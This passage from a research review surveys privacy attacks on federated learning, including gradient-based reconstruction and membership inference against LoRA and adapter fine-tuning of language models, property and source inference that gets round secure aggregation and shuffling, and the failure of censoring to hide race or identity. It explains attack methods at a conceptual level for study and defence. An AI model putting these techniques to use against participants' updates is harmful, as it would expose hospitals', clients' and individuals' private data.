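Participants who adapt a large language model together often train only a small number of parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights W and add the product of two thin matrices B and A, so a layer with input h outputs (W + BA)h. They share gradients only for A and B. Because these updates are very small compared with the model and the embedding table is usually frozen, LoRA might seem to prevent others from inferring properties of a participant's training data.

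The gradient still contains the inputs, however. For A it is

∂L/∂A = Σ (Bᵀδ) hᵀ

summed over the tokens in the batch, where δ is the error passed back to the layer. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the representations h. The frozen part of the model is known to everyone, so an adversary can calculate the representation of any sentence they suspect and check whether it is a combination of those rows. If it is, the sentence was probably in the batch.

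Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, use a test of this kind. Their adversary is a server that receives each participant's update separately and needs only one round. In most of their experiments, on four language models and four collections of text, the test's answers were nearly 100 per cent correct. The adversary must already have the exact text, not a paraphrase.

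Another common design inserts small trainable layers, called adapters, between the frozen ones, and sometimes puts one directly after the embedding table. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, found that this lets an adversary recover the word list again. The adversary tests whether each vocabulary word's frozen row fits the adapter's gradient, then assembles sentences and checks them against an adapter further up. The attack recovered batches of 128 sentences almost word for word with Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, but recovered nothing from batches of 64 film reviews with GPT2-Large.

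The attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the adapter has units in its narrowest layer. In the main experiments that layer was half as wide as the model, and narrower adapters leaked less. The attack still had a success rate of about 65 per cent when 90 per cent of the gradient entries were set to zero. This agrees with the results of Melis and colleagues, who found that sharing only a tenth of the entries gave poor protection. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not carry over directly to other ways of training a small part of a model.

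An earlier reconstruction attack on LoRA itself works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is the number of rows in A. The rank is typically between 1 and 64, so a few sentences usually exceed it. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this limit by using a dishonest server that sends out a tampered model. Each column of B in this model collects the gradient of a different position in the text, and the positions are spread over several layers. The server recovered 99.5 per cent of the tokens from batches of 8 Yelp reviews, cut to 16 tokens each, and 44 per cent from batches of 64. The tampered model may do badly at its task, but the attack needs only one round, so it can finish before anybody notices.

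These experiments aim at whole texts or exact matches. None of them tests the 2018 question of whether a batch of reviews was about psychiatrists can be inferred from LoRA updates too small for reconstruction. There is reason to expect that this inference would often work, because a shared subject affects all the representations in a batch similarly, and Li and colleagues found that larger uniform batches made properties easier to infer.

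The nearest evidence comes from finished adapters. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 LoRA adapters on 18 datasets from five areas: medicine, programming, mathematics, foreign languages and creative writing. A classifier then predicted the area of adapters whose dataset it had never seen, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. It was right for 64 per cent of them when given only the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine, 61 per cent when given the model's activations, and 42 per cent when given summary statistics of the adapter's weights. With so few datasets, the 42 per cent is not reliably better than chance.

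Rane's result is also less surprising than the Yelp result. An adapter trained on medical questions is supposed to be good at medicine, so the subject of its training data is nearly the same as its main task. A test closer to the Yelp experiment could use adapters that were all trained on medical texts and try to infer which specialists the patients had seen.

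## Finding out whose data has the property

When Bob and the adversary are the only participants, anything the adversary infers must be about Bob. In a larger group, the adversary sees only a sum, in which the other participants' photos partly obscure the effect of Bob's. Even a reliable "yes" means only that someone in the group has photos of Alice.

### How a sum hides one participant

Melis and colleagues ran their passive attack with 4 to 30 participants, a range they chose to match groups of hospitals or research institutes. They split the training data evenly among the participants, but only the target and the adversary had data with the property. The adversary had to identify the training steps in which the target's batch contained such data.

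In experiments on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an attacker inferred race "black" from a gender classifier and sunglasses from a smile classifier. The AUC for both was 1.0 with two participants, around 0.8 with 12, and lower still with more.

A rough calculation shows why the attack weakens as more participants join. Suppose a batch with the property shifts the adversary's score by a fixed amount, and each honest participant's batch adds the same amount of independent random variation. The total variation then grows with the square root of the number of honest participants, while the shift stays the same. An AUC of 0.8 with 12 participants would correspond to about 0.7 with 30 participants and 0.54 with 1,000. With two participants it would correspond to 0.997, which agrees with the perfect two-party scores.

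This dilution affects text less. When Melis and colleagues repeated the test on Yelp authors, the AUC for some of them barely fell even with 30 participants. The embedding table's gradient now lists the words of all honest participants together, so common words don't help the adversary. If 29 participants each train on 32 reviews, a word that occurs in one review in 200 will be on nearly every list. But a word that other people use in one review in 10,000 will be on only about 9 per cent of the lists by chance, so it still points to the author who uses it regularly. Melis and colleagues likewise suspect that unusual combinations of words identified these authors.

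Melis and colleagues also tested the attack on model averaging, which hides more from the adversary, using FaceScrub with three and five participants. The adversary trained the batch property classifier on averaged updates that it computed locally, with and without photos of a certain person. In eight trials, 80 per cent of one honest participant's photos showed the person, and in eight control trials no participant's photos did. The classifier's scores were much higher in the first eight trials than in the controls for persons 1 and 3, but the attack failed for persons 2 and 4. These two had also been harder to find with only two participants, so the difficulty probably lies in how the model represents their faces.

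The successful cases favoured the adversary. With five participants, four of them honest, a person who appears in 80 per cent of one participant's photos appears in a fifth of all the honest participants' photos. With three participants, the share is two fifths. Few people appear in such a large share of a group's photos.

### From "somebody" to Bob

An adversary who detects Alice in the sum does not know whether one participant holds all her photos or several hold a few each. Melis and colleagues point out that the leak can still do harm, because a person's presence in the photos can reveal a relationship, and a list of places can reveal an address or a religion. To identify the owner, the adversary needs information from outside the training. Participants often know who the others are because they have to communicate. If only one of them is connected to Alice on a social network, the photos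 are probably that person's.

An adversary can also work out whose data has a property from when the property appears. In another model-averaging experiment, the adversary trained with one honest participant for 250 rounds, and then a third participant joined whose photos showed person 1. The adversary's score for person 1 rose from around 0 to almost 1 right afterwards. Melis and colleagues call these scores AUCs, but they are more likely the classifier's outputs, because an AUC of 0 would mean that the classifier ranked every case the wrong way round. The experiment did not test a newcomer without photos of person 1, so some of the jump could have come from adding any new dataset.

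Whenever somebody joins, leaves or drops out of a real group, the other members would have a chance to find out whose data has the property. If a clinic joins a hospital network on 1 March and signs of a rare disease appear in the updates that day, the other members can infer that the signs come from the clinic's data.

### What secure aggregation hides

Participants in plain federated learning see only sums of updates, but the server receives each update separately and so knows whose data it came from. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), the sites of an oilfield company jointly train a model to detect attacks on their networks. The server could estimate each site's mix of attack types from its update, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. Its top three guesses included a site's most common attack type 70 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

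Secure aggregation is meant to stop this. Each client (this literature's term for a participant) adds a random mask to every number in its update before sending it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve, and the masks of all clients add up to zero. Suppose the limit is 100, and three clients hold the numbers 5, 2 and 7 with masks 31, 84 and 85, which add up to 200 and so wrap around to 0. The clients send 36, 86 and 92. Each of these could stand for any number, but they add up to 214, which wraps around to 14, the correct total.

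*PVBRF-ID* tests a variant of this method in which each site splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to two different servers. When a server had only one part, its estimate of a site's attack types had a correlation of 0.00 with the truth. When the two servers pooled their parts, they learned as much as they would have from the plain update.

Either way, the server learns the sum of the clients' updates, which is what a curious participant could already learn. If the same clients take part in every round, their contributions to the sum are hard to separate. But federated learning often selects different clients each round to save communication, and the server knows which ones it selected.

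Take three clients, A, B and C, and suppose a detector assigns every update a score for glasses. The detector is linear, meaning that the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. The server sees the following:

| Round | Clients | Score of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.9 |
| 2 | A and C | 1.1 |
| 3 | B and C | 0.4 |

Each client is counted in two of the three scores, so the scores add up to 2.4, twice the total of 1.2 for A, B and C. Subtracting the third score from 1.2 leaves 0.8 for A, subtracting the second leaves 0.1 for B, and subtracting the first leaves 0.3 for C. The masks worked as designed in every round, but the scores still show that client A is the most likely to have photos of people with glasses.

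This calculation assumes that each client's score stays the same, but in practice it changes with the model and the batch. If A's score had been 1.0 in round 2, the second sum would have been 1.3, and the same arithmetic would have given 0.9, 0.0 and 0.4. An error in one client's score spreads to all the others, so a real attack needs many more rounds than clients.

### Recovering one number per client

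*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) turned this idea into a practical attack. The server follows the protocol and only keeps records, so clients can't detect the attack. An earlier method estimated each client's whole average update from the sums, then applied a detector to it. For one of the networks in the 2023 experiments, that would mean estimating about 62,000 numbers per client, and small errors in them can add up in the detector. The 2023 attack instead applies the detector to the sums and estimates only one score per client. This requires a linear detector, so the random forest used in the 2018 attack would not work.

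The server works in four steps:

1. For every round r, it computes updates on auxiliary data with and without the property and trains a linear detector on them.
2. It applies each detector to auxiliary updates kept out of its training, and notes how the scores spread with the property and without it.
3. It scores the sum it received in each round and estimates an average score for each client by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimates towards zero.
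4. It searches for the scores of each client in each round, and the yes-or-no answers, that are most probable given the spreads from step 2. The scores have to fit the sums and the averages from step 3.

In step 3 the server minimises

Σᵣ vᵣ (sᵣ − Σᵢ aᵣᵢ xᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ xᵢ²

where sᵣ is the score of the sum in round r, aᵣᵢ is 1 if client i took part in that round and 0 if not, and xᵢ is the average score to be found. The weight vᵣ is close to 1 if the detector for that round separates the two kinds of update well, and close to 0 if they overlap. The last term prevents a few noisy rounds from producing extreme estimates. It makes them slightly wrong on average but much less erratic.

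Step 4 uses the scores to decide whose data has the property. Suppose that scores average 0.7 with glasses and 0.2 without, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A's score of 0.8 is about 80 times as probable if A has photos with glasses as it is if A has none. C's score of 0.3 is about 6.5 times as probable if C has none. Rounds with a poor detector give ratios close to 1, so they hardly affect the result.

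In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five clients had the property. The models classified small images of digits, clothes, and animals or vehicles. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, and guessing that every client had the property would score 0.18. When the property was possession of one particular image, their method peaked at 0.79 in one setting and stayed fairly stable. The earlier method peaked at 0.83 after 20 rounds and then dropped quickly, and an adversary would not have known when to stop.

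The other properties were forms of sabotage. Some clients reversed the sign of their updates or trained to increase the model's errors, and the server tried to identify them. This was easier than detecting a single image, because sabotage changes the whole update and one image changes it only slightly. In one of these tests, the earlier method found all five saboteurs with no false alarms, while the new one scored 0.76.

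The attack weakens as the number of clients grows. Kerkouche and colleagues kept five saboteurs and went from 50 clients to 100 and then 200. The earlier method's F1 score fell from 1.00 to 0.69 and then to 0.21. Their own method's score fell less, but the method needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients before its results stabilized.

None of these tests involved a trait such as glasses. A trait that most of a client's photos share should leave a stronger mark than a single image, which would help the adversary. But every client in the tests held a random sample of the same collection. Real participants differ in cameras, customs and clientele all at once, and a detector for glasses might react to one of those differences instead. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists property inference as a threat that may survive secure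 aggregation, but the datasets it gives for that threat contain the same digits, animals and vehicles.

One way to block the attack is to hide who took part. *VeilFL* (2026) describes a system that accepts updates only from registered clients without revealing which of them joined a given round. However, Kerkouche and colleagues note that side information can reveal the participants, so the server may still be able to identify them.

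### A server that chooses its sums

Waiting for the selection of clients to change is slow. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) avoids the wait by assuming a secure aggregation service that lets the server request the sum of the updates from any sufficiently large subset of clients, several times in the same round. Its purpose is to enforce licences. A publisher hides a watermark in its documents, such as invented facts about invented people, and wants to know which institutions trained on them without permission. The watermark is unrelated to the model's task, so it is a subset property with an unknown owner.

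For each of ten clients, the server requested five sums that included the client and five that did not, choosing the other clients at random. The difference between the two groups' averages equals the client's update plus remnants of the other clients' updates, which cancel out on average. The publisher then checked whether adding this estimate to the shared model strengthened the watermark. When Zhang and colleagues scored clients' true updates without subtracting the shared model's score, they falsely accused at least 57 per cent of the innocent clients, because the model had already learned the watermark in earlier rounds.

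Ten clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, for five rounds, and three of them used the watermarked documents. The method identified all three and flagged no others, and it worked equally well with up to 100 clients. It did worse when the clients' data differed strongly, identifying only 67 per cent of the clients with watermarked documents in one such test. Watermarks are also a favourable case because they are designed to be detectable.

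The privacy of the other data depends on the server not requesting certain sums. If two requested sums differ by exactly one client, subtracting them gives that client's update. Zhang and colleagues make the server discard such choices and draw again, but a curious server with the same access could keep them.

### Updates without a name

Some systems remove the sender's name from each update instead of adding the updates together. An intermediary called a shuffler collects the updates and passes them on in random order. *Fingerprint Attack* (2023) questioned whether this is enough to hide the sender, since a client's gradients may be recognisable without a name.

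In *Protection against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026) show how a server can undo the shuffle. Their adversary already knows that a patient's record was in the training data and wants to know which hospital supplied it, since learning that it came from a cancer hospital would reveal the diagnosis. The adversary has a few similar records from the target hospital, as a drug company might, and tests every anonymous model on them. The most accurate model probably belongs to that hospital. Shuffling each layer separately does not help much, because the adversary can match just the last layer to the hospital and use the average of the others. Even when every weight is shuffled separately, the adversary can test the candidates for the last layer one weight at a time.

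Their defence breaks the numbers into bits before shuffling. For example, the number 3 on a scale up to 5 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Once the shuffler has mixed all the clients' bits, the server can count the ones but learns nothing else from them. To send fewer bits, the clients first replace each number with its remainders after several divisions. A number up to 1,000 would need 1,000 bits, but its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 need about 30 bits in total and still determine the number.

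Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2024) tested a preliminary version on handwritten digits with ten clients. It reduced the adversary's success from 44.5 to 14.7 per cent, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The 2026 version reduced it to the level of guessing. The count of ones is in effect a sum, so the arithmetic with changing groups of clients should also apply to a server that learns only that count.

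An adversary can also link updates without knowing anything about a particular client. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which each client adds random noise to its update and tells the server how much, so that the server can give noisier updates less weight. In the attack, the server trains a second network on artificial examples to remove noise of the stated strength. It compares the cleaned updates from different rounds and assumes the most similar ones come from the same client. This works because a client's data push the model in a similar direction each round.

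The matches were correct 18 per cent of the time without the cleaning and 76 per cent with it. In a dataset of household electricity use, the server could distinguish homes active by day from homes active by night, which a burglar might use to work out when nobody is in. Inferences about clients' data were right 78 per cent of the time without shuffling and 69 per cent with ordinary shuffling. Clients that had added little noise were the most exposed.

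Linked updates are still anonymous, but they let the adversary collect evidence about one household over many rounds, and a single outside clue can then tie all of it to that household. Riya and colleagues propose shuffling weight by weight among clients with similar noise levels, which lowered the inference accuracy to 33 per cent. They concede that this protection fails in a small group where every client has chosen a different noise level, because there is nobody to shuffle with. Shuffling among clients regardless of noise level would avoid the problem, but it made the model's forecasts clearly worse.

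*UnlinkableDFL* (2026) addresses information that leaks outside the updates, such as who sends a message and when. Participants relay and mix pieces of one another's updates without a central server, so an observer of the network could do no better than guess who sent a message.

### Many phones or a few hospitals

Attacks on sums are a much greater threat to a small group of hospitals than to a million phones. The rough calculation above gives an AUC barely better than guessing for a single step with 1,000 participants. The method of Kerkouche and colleagues would need about 200 rounds for 100 hospitals but two million rounds for a million phones, and a phone that takes part only occasionally adds little evidence. Melis and colleagues list the small number of participants as a limitation of their attacks.

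Having many participants offers protection only if they are real. Raj and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under many identities, usually to corrupt the model. Such attacks would also weaken secure aggregation, because an attacker who controls 999 of 1,000 phones can subtract those phones' updates from the sum to get the remaining participant's update.

Phones may also lack secure aggregation, without which the server sees each phone's update separately and a large group no longer helps hide whose data has the property. Kerkouche and colleagues say secure aggregation takes little computation, but *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of sensors in vehicles, describes the coordination it requires as unsuitable for many small devices.

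When the participants are hospitals, there are few of them, and the adversary usually knows their names. If all of them take part in every round, each sum covers the same hospitals, and the server cannot separate their contributions. If one hospital misses a round, the server can start to isolate its contribution by subtracting sums that exclude it from sums that include it. The hospital with the most unusual patients is likely to stand out first. *FinP*, a framework for spreading privacy risk more evenly, is based on the observation that participants with atypical data are the most exposed to attacks that trace a record to its source.

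A dishonest server can widen such differences. In *Where Does This Data Come From?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) have the server make the shared model worse on one known record before sending it out. Only the hospital that holds the record repairs the damage during its own training. The server needs to see each hospital's update separately, so secure aggregation would hinder the attack.

Small groups therefore depend heavily on secure aggregation, and some use no other protection. *FPLIER* (2026), a biomedical project, uses it without adding noise and runs experiments to find conditions that appear safe in practice. These experiments test membership inference, so they don't show whether a partner could tell which hospital treats an unusual number of patients with a particular disease.

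## Trying to keep a gender classifier from learning race and identity

Secure aggregation and shuffling hide who sent an update but do not change what the update contains. The update carries traces of race or glasses because the model's inner layers respond to them, whatever the main task. If the inner layers of a gender classifier responded to gender alone, the batch property classifier could infer little, even in a group of two. Princeton CITP's *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a blog post about the research behind the 2018 attack, ends with a call for "least-privilege" models that "learn only what they need for their task – and nothing more".

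Song and Shmatikov, two of the four researchers who devised that attack, then tested whether the available methods could produce such a model. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019; published at ICLR 2020), they concluded that the methods could not. They call the problem overlearning, meaning that a model trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes that the task does not require.

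### Race and identity in the last layer

Song and Shmatikov attacked trained models that were in use. A company can split such a model in two to reduce the work a phone does and keep photos private. The phone runs the lower layers and sends the resulting representation to a server, which runs the rest. Split learning trains a model with the same division, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* describes it as particularly suitable for phones and wearables.

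The server never receives the photo, but its operator can still try to infer the person's race from the representation that the phone sends. The operator runs the phone's part of the model on auxiliary photos labelled by race, trains a small neural network on the resulting representations instead of on gradients, and applies it to the target's representation.

Song and Shmatikov tested for race on UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face photos, and for identity on 74,000 FaceScrub photos of 500 people. In both tests the model's main task was to classify gender, and the adversary saw only the output of its last inner layer, 64 numbers per photo. This layer should be the most specialised for gender, but the adversary inferred race correctly for 62 per cent of new photos, against 43 per cent for always guessing the most common race. The adversary also identified the right person out of 500 for 34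 per cent of photos, against 1.4 per cent for guessing.

Song and Shmatikov present race and identity as statistically unrelated to gender, based on Cramér's V, which is 0 when two attributes are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. They report 0.035 for race and 0.044 for identity. The identity figure cannot be right, because each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender and the value should be 1. Dividing by the number of people instead of the number of genders in the formula gives almost exactly 0.044. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion about identity, because an adversary who knew only a person's gender would name the right person less than 3 per cent of the time.

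They also trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tested them on faces of all four races. The adversary inferred race correctly for 61 to 62 per cent of photos, almost the same as before. Because each classifier was trained on only one race, it could not have learned to tell races apart during training. The adversary's auxiliary photos introduced the differences between races, and the classifiers' representations happened to preserve them.

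Much larger models show the same effect. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that turn brain scans into representations. A random forest trained on the representations inferred the patient's sex with 68 to 95 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nobody had trained these models to recognise sex. The result is less surprising than the one for the gender classifier because these models are meant to produce general representations useful for many tasks.

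### Two ways to censor a representation

Censoring means training a model so that its representation z helps predict the label y but not a chosen sensitive attribute s. Song and Shmatikov tested two forms of censoring.

In adversarial censoring, a second network called the discriminator tries to predict s from z during training. The discriminator adjusts its weights to do this as well as possible, while the model adjusts its own weights to minimise

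main-task loss − γ · discriminator's loss

The minus sign rewards the model for making the discriminator fail, and γ sets the weight of this reward. Ideally, training ends with a z that supports good gender prediction but from which the discriminator can only guess race.

Information-theoretic censoring has no opponent. Mutual information, written I(a, b), measures how much knowing a tells about b, and is zero if the two are independent. Training tries to maximise

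I(z, y) − β·I(z, x) − λ·I(z, s)

so z should be informative about the label, while carrying little about the input x in general and about s in particular. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a neural network, so in practice a third network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the photo from z and s together. As the decoder receives the race separately, z does not need to contain it. A penalty on everything z says about the photo then makes it wasteful to keep race there.

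The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the seven datasets. In each pair of rows, the first row is the main task and the second is the attribute the adversary inferred from the last inner layer.

| Task or attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (UTKFace) | 52.3 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender (FaceScrub) | 53.5 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
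| Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoors or outdoors (photos of places) | 56.2 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| Type of place | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Author's age group (tweets) | 45.2 | 76.2 | 58.0 | not tested |
| Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not tested |

Adversarial censoring barely affected the face classifiers' accuracy, but it also did little to hide identity. On the tweets, it reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the adversary could still often identify the author. Accuracy fell most for a face recogniser whose sensitive attribute was whether two people appeared in the same photo, from 77 per cent to 52 per cent with adversarial censoring and to 30 per cent with information-theoretic censoring.

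Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned attributes, but their results on photos of places do not fit this well. There, information-theoretic censoring reduced the adversary's accuracy to 2.3 per cent, close to guessing, while the main task lost less than two points. So censoring sometimes works, at least against the attack they used, but nobody could have predicted that it would work for places and fail for faces.

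Stronger censoring didn't help much. With a larger γ, the FaceScrub classifier predicted gender less accurately, while the adversary did about as well as before. For race in UTKFace, a larger γ even made the adversary more accurate. Increasing β reduced the leak, but some models then failed to learn their main task at all.

Earlier studies reported better results for adversarial censoring, partly because they tested it with logistic regression, a much weaker method than the discriminator used in training. Song and Shmatikov gave the adversary a network of the same design as the discriminator, which was enough to expose the method's flaw. The model learns to defeat the discriminator it faces during training, but an adversary can train a new one afterwards, when the representation no longer changes. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026)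 reports the same failure. The discriminator's predictions grew less accurate during training, but a classifier trained later still recovered the attribute.

### Undoing the censoring

Song and Shmatikov then built an attack for censored representations. The adversary trains a model of their own on the auxiliary photos, with identity as its main task and no censoring, so its representation z_aux is good for telling people apart. Next they train a one-layer network T to turn the censored representation z of each auxiliary photo into something close to z_aux, by minimising

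‖T(z) − z_aux‖²

At the same time, they train a classifier to predict identity from T(z). They have only z for the target's photo, but that is the only input T requires.

On FaceScrub, the attack raised the accuracy for identity after adversarial censoring from 30 to 40 per cent. On UTKFace, it raised the accuracy for race from 53 to 59 per cent, not far below the 62 per cent without censoring. It was less effective against information-theoretic censoring, raising the accuracy for identity from 11 to 16 per cent.

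T(z) is calculated from z alone, so it can't contain anything about the photo that z lacked. The censored representation must therefore have contained enough information to identify the person 40 per cent of the time, and the first attack failed to extract it. The 40 per cent is also higher than the 34 per cent for the uncensored model. But Song and Shmatikov do not report the new attack on uncensored representations, so some of the improvement may come from a better way of training the adversary's classifier, which would presumably improve the attack on those too.

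This is a problem for anyone who relies on censoring. An adversary's low score shows only that this particular adversary failed.

### The layers nobody censored

Censoring usually applies to the last inner layer, but an adversary who holds the whole model can use any layer. Song and Shmatikov tested this by re-purposing the gender classifier. They kept its trained lower layers, replaced the rest and trained the result to recognise identities, using 2 to 10 per cent as many photos as the original training set. The re-purposed model was 7 to 15 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same photos. Re-purposing made practically no difference on medical records, where the task was to predict mortality risk and the attribute was age.

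They then censored the FaceScrub classifier one layer at a time. Censoring either of the top two layers barely reduced gender accuracy but left the lower layers useful for recognising people. Censoring the first convolutional layer at γ = 0.75 removed the advantage of re-purposing any layer and lowered gender accuracy by about 4.5 points. At γ = 1, gender accuracy fell by 45 points, to the level of guessing.

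An update in collaborative learning contains the gradients of all layers, so the low layers would need censoring, where censoring hurts the model most.

Large language models have a similar weakness. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays and tried to keep the patient's recorded race out of the representation of the prompt's last token. They attached a discriminator to that representation and reversed its gradients. An adversary using the representation then did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five groups. The average of the representations of all the prompt's tokens, which a hospital might store to make documents searchable, still revealed race much more reliably. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the exact representation that a system stores or passes on.

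### Learned, or left over?

Song and Shmatikov suggest that overlearning depends on how varied the data are within each class. The class "woman" in FaceScrub contains photos of many different women. They conjecture that a network has to learn general features of faces to recognize them all as women, and that these features also distinguish one person from another. With only a few women in the class, a simpler solution would be enough.

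To test this, Song and Shmatikov trained one gender classifier on photos of 50 people and another on the same number of photos of 500 people. The layers of the first stayed closer to their random starting state. This fits the conjecture but is weak support for it, because it is one comparison on one dataset, and distance from the starting state is not the same as the ability to recognise people. A more direct test would compare how well an adversary can infer identity from each classifier, but they do not report one.

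They also compared gender classifiers with models trained to recognise race or identity, and found that the lower layers of both came to represent photos in very similar ways early in training. This might be because both learn the same general features, or because their lower layers' representations are still close to the raw pixels. The same doubt applies to the layer plots from 2018.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) supports the second explanation. It found that even the higher layers of untrained networks represented many input features to some degree, and that training made the relevant features easier to extract and suppressed the irrelevant ones. If this explanation is right, race is in the gender classifier's last layer because training did not remove it. Song and Shmatikov compare their adversary only with guessing, not with an adversary who uses an untrained network,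 so their results do not show how much of the 62 per cent is learned.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) has evidence that training can both remove and add information a task does not need. Small networks trained on a simple decision task involving colours ended up with almost no usable information about colour in the last layer. In another experiment, a network was trained only on coarse categories, yet information about the finer categories within them increased early in training. Identity is a finer category within gender, so the leak of identity may well be learned during training, while the leak of race may mostly be information that training did not remove.

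The difference matters to a defender because a method that stops the model from learning an attribute does not remove information that was there from the start.

### A limit on least-privilege models

The 2019 experiments left open whether better censoring would work. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions no method can produce a useful representation that reveals nothing beyond its task. Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each program gets only the access it needs to do its job.

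Anyone who receives a useful representation can predict the label, and with it whatever the label implies. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage, and no model can avoid it. For a label Y and an attribute S, it is the success rate of the best guess at S by someone who knows only Y. In LFWA+, a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with more labels, "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31. If each label split the photos evenly, an adversary who knew one could guess the other correctly about 65 per cent of the time. A person who asks an app to rate their looks may not expect to reveal their gender, though the adversary's measured gain in this dataset was small.

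Fundamental leakage does not count against the representation Z. What counts is how much better the adversary does with Z than with the label alone:

leakage of S = log₂ ( Pr[right about S, knowing Z and Y] / Pr[right about S, knowing only Y] )

Usefulness has the same form:

usefulness = log₂ ( Pr[right about Y, knowing Z] / Pr[right about Y, by guessing the most common label] )

Leakage and usefulness are both measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles how often the guesser is right. By the theorem, if every input could carry any of the labels, some attribute's leakage is at least as large as the usefulness of Z. This holds for every training method and every kind of network.

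A model with 90 per cent accuracy on a task with two equally common labels has a usefulness of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. There is therefore some attribute that an adversary can guess correctly at least 1.8 times as often with the representation as from the label alone.

One example of such an attribute is a number S assigned to each photo. Suppose the representation consists only of the classifier's answer, "man" or "woman", and whoever labelled the photos made a random mistake on one in ten, so that answer and label agree 90 per cent of the time. S is 0 if they disagree and otherwise a random number from 1 to 9. Each of the ten values then has a probability of 10 per cent, so an adversary who knows only the label guesses S correctly 10 per cent of the time. An adversary who also has the answer can compare the two. If they disagree, which happens 10 per cent of the time, S must be 0 and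 the adversary is always right. If they agree, the adversary picks a number from 1 to 9 and is right in a ninth of the remaining 90 per cent, which is another 10 per cent. The adversary is therefore right 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as with the label alone, so the leakage is one bit.

The proof uses an equally artificial attribute, roughly "which exact photo is this?", with common photos split into numbered copies so that nearly all values are equally likely. The most that any attribute can leak through Z is

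log₂ Σ_z max_x Pr[z | x]

For each possible representation z, the sum includes the probability that the photo x most likely to produce z does produce it. If there are two possible answers, each certain for some photo, the sum is 1 + 1 and the result is again one bit. Knowing the label would reduce the sum only if it ruled out some photos, and it rules out none if every photo could have either label.

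### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that anybody would want to hide it. In the example, the attribute is little more than whether the photo's label is wrong. The leak can also be small in absolute terms. If one photo in a hundred were labelled wrongly, the same construction with a hundred values would raise the adversary's success from 1 to 2 per cent. With one wrong label in a million, the adversary's chance would still double, but only from one in a million to two in a million.

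The limit disappears when the input fully determines the label. Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation can then exist that reveals nothing beyond the label, namely the label itself. This exception offers little help in practice, because a phone would have to run the whole classifier to send only the label, and would no longer need the server.

Label uncertainty depends on the task. Stadler and colleagues argue that it is common, since labelling is error-prone and people disagree about whether a face is smiling. Diagnoses are often uncertain too. But the gender label of a well-known actor in FaceScrub has little uncertainty, apart from errors in the dataset.

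The 2019 results show how little the theorem constrains the leakage of race. The UTKFace classifier predicted gender correctly 1.73 times as often as guessing would, a usefulness of 0.79 bits. With its last layer, the adversary predicted race correctly 1.46 times as often as guessing would, a leakage of 0.55 bits. Race therefore leaked less than the theorem's minimum for the worst attribute, and the theorem would hold even if race did not leak at all. Identity in FaceScrub leaked far more than the minimum. The adversary identified people correctly at least 11 times as often as the gender label would allow, though the classifier predicted gender correctly only 1.85 times as often as guessing would.

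Stadler and colleagues point out two ways around their result. One is to study tasks whose labels are certain. The other is to protect only against attributes that somebody could feasibly identify, which would exclude artificial ones like the number S. They note that the second approach would need different mathematics and would give up the promise that the model learns "nothing else". It seems more useful to someone deciding whether to share a representation, because real adversaries look for things like race and illness.

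The theorem also rules out a hope that Melis and colleagues expressed in 2018. They had found that differential privacy, a formal guarantee that relies on adding noise, reduced accuracy too much, and suggested least-privilege models as an alternative that would lose less. Stadler and colleagues show that the version of differential privacy in which each person adds noise to their own data also satisfies the least-privilege rule, and that both face the same limit on usefulness.

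### Twelve attributes and a "whack-a-mole" effect

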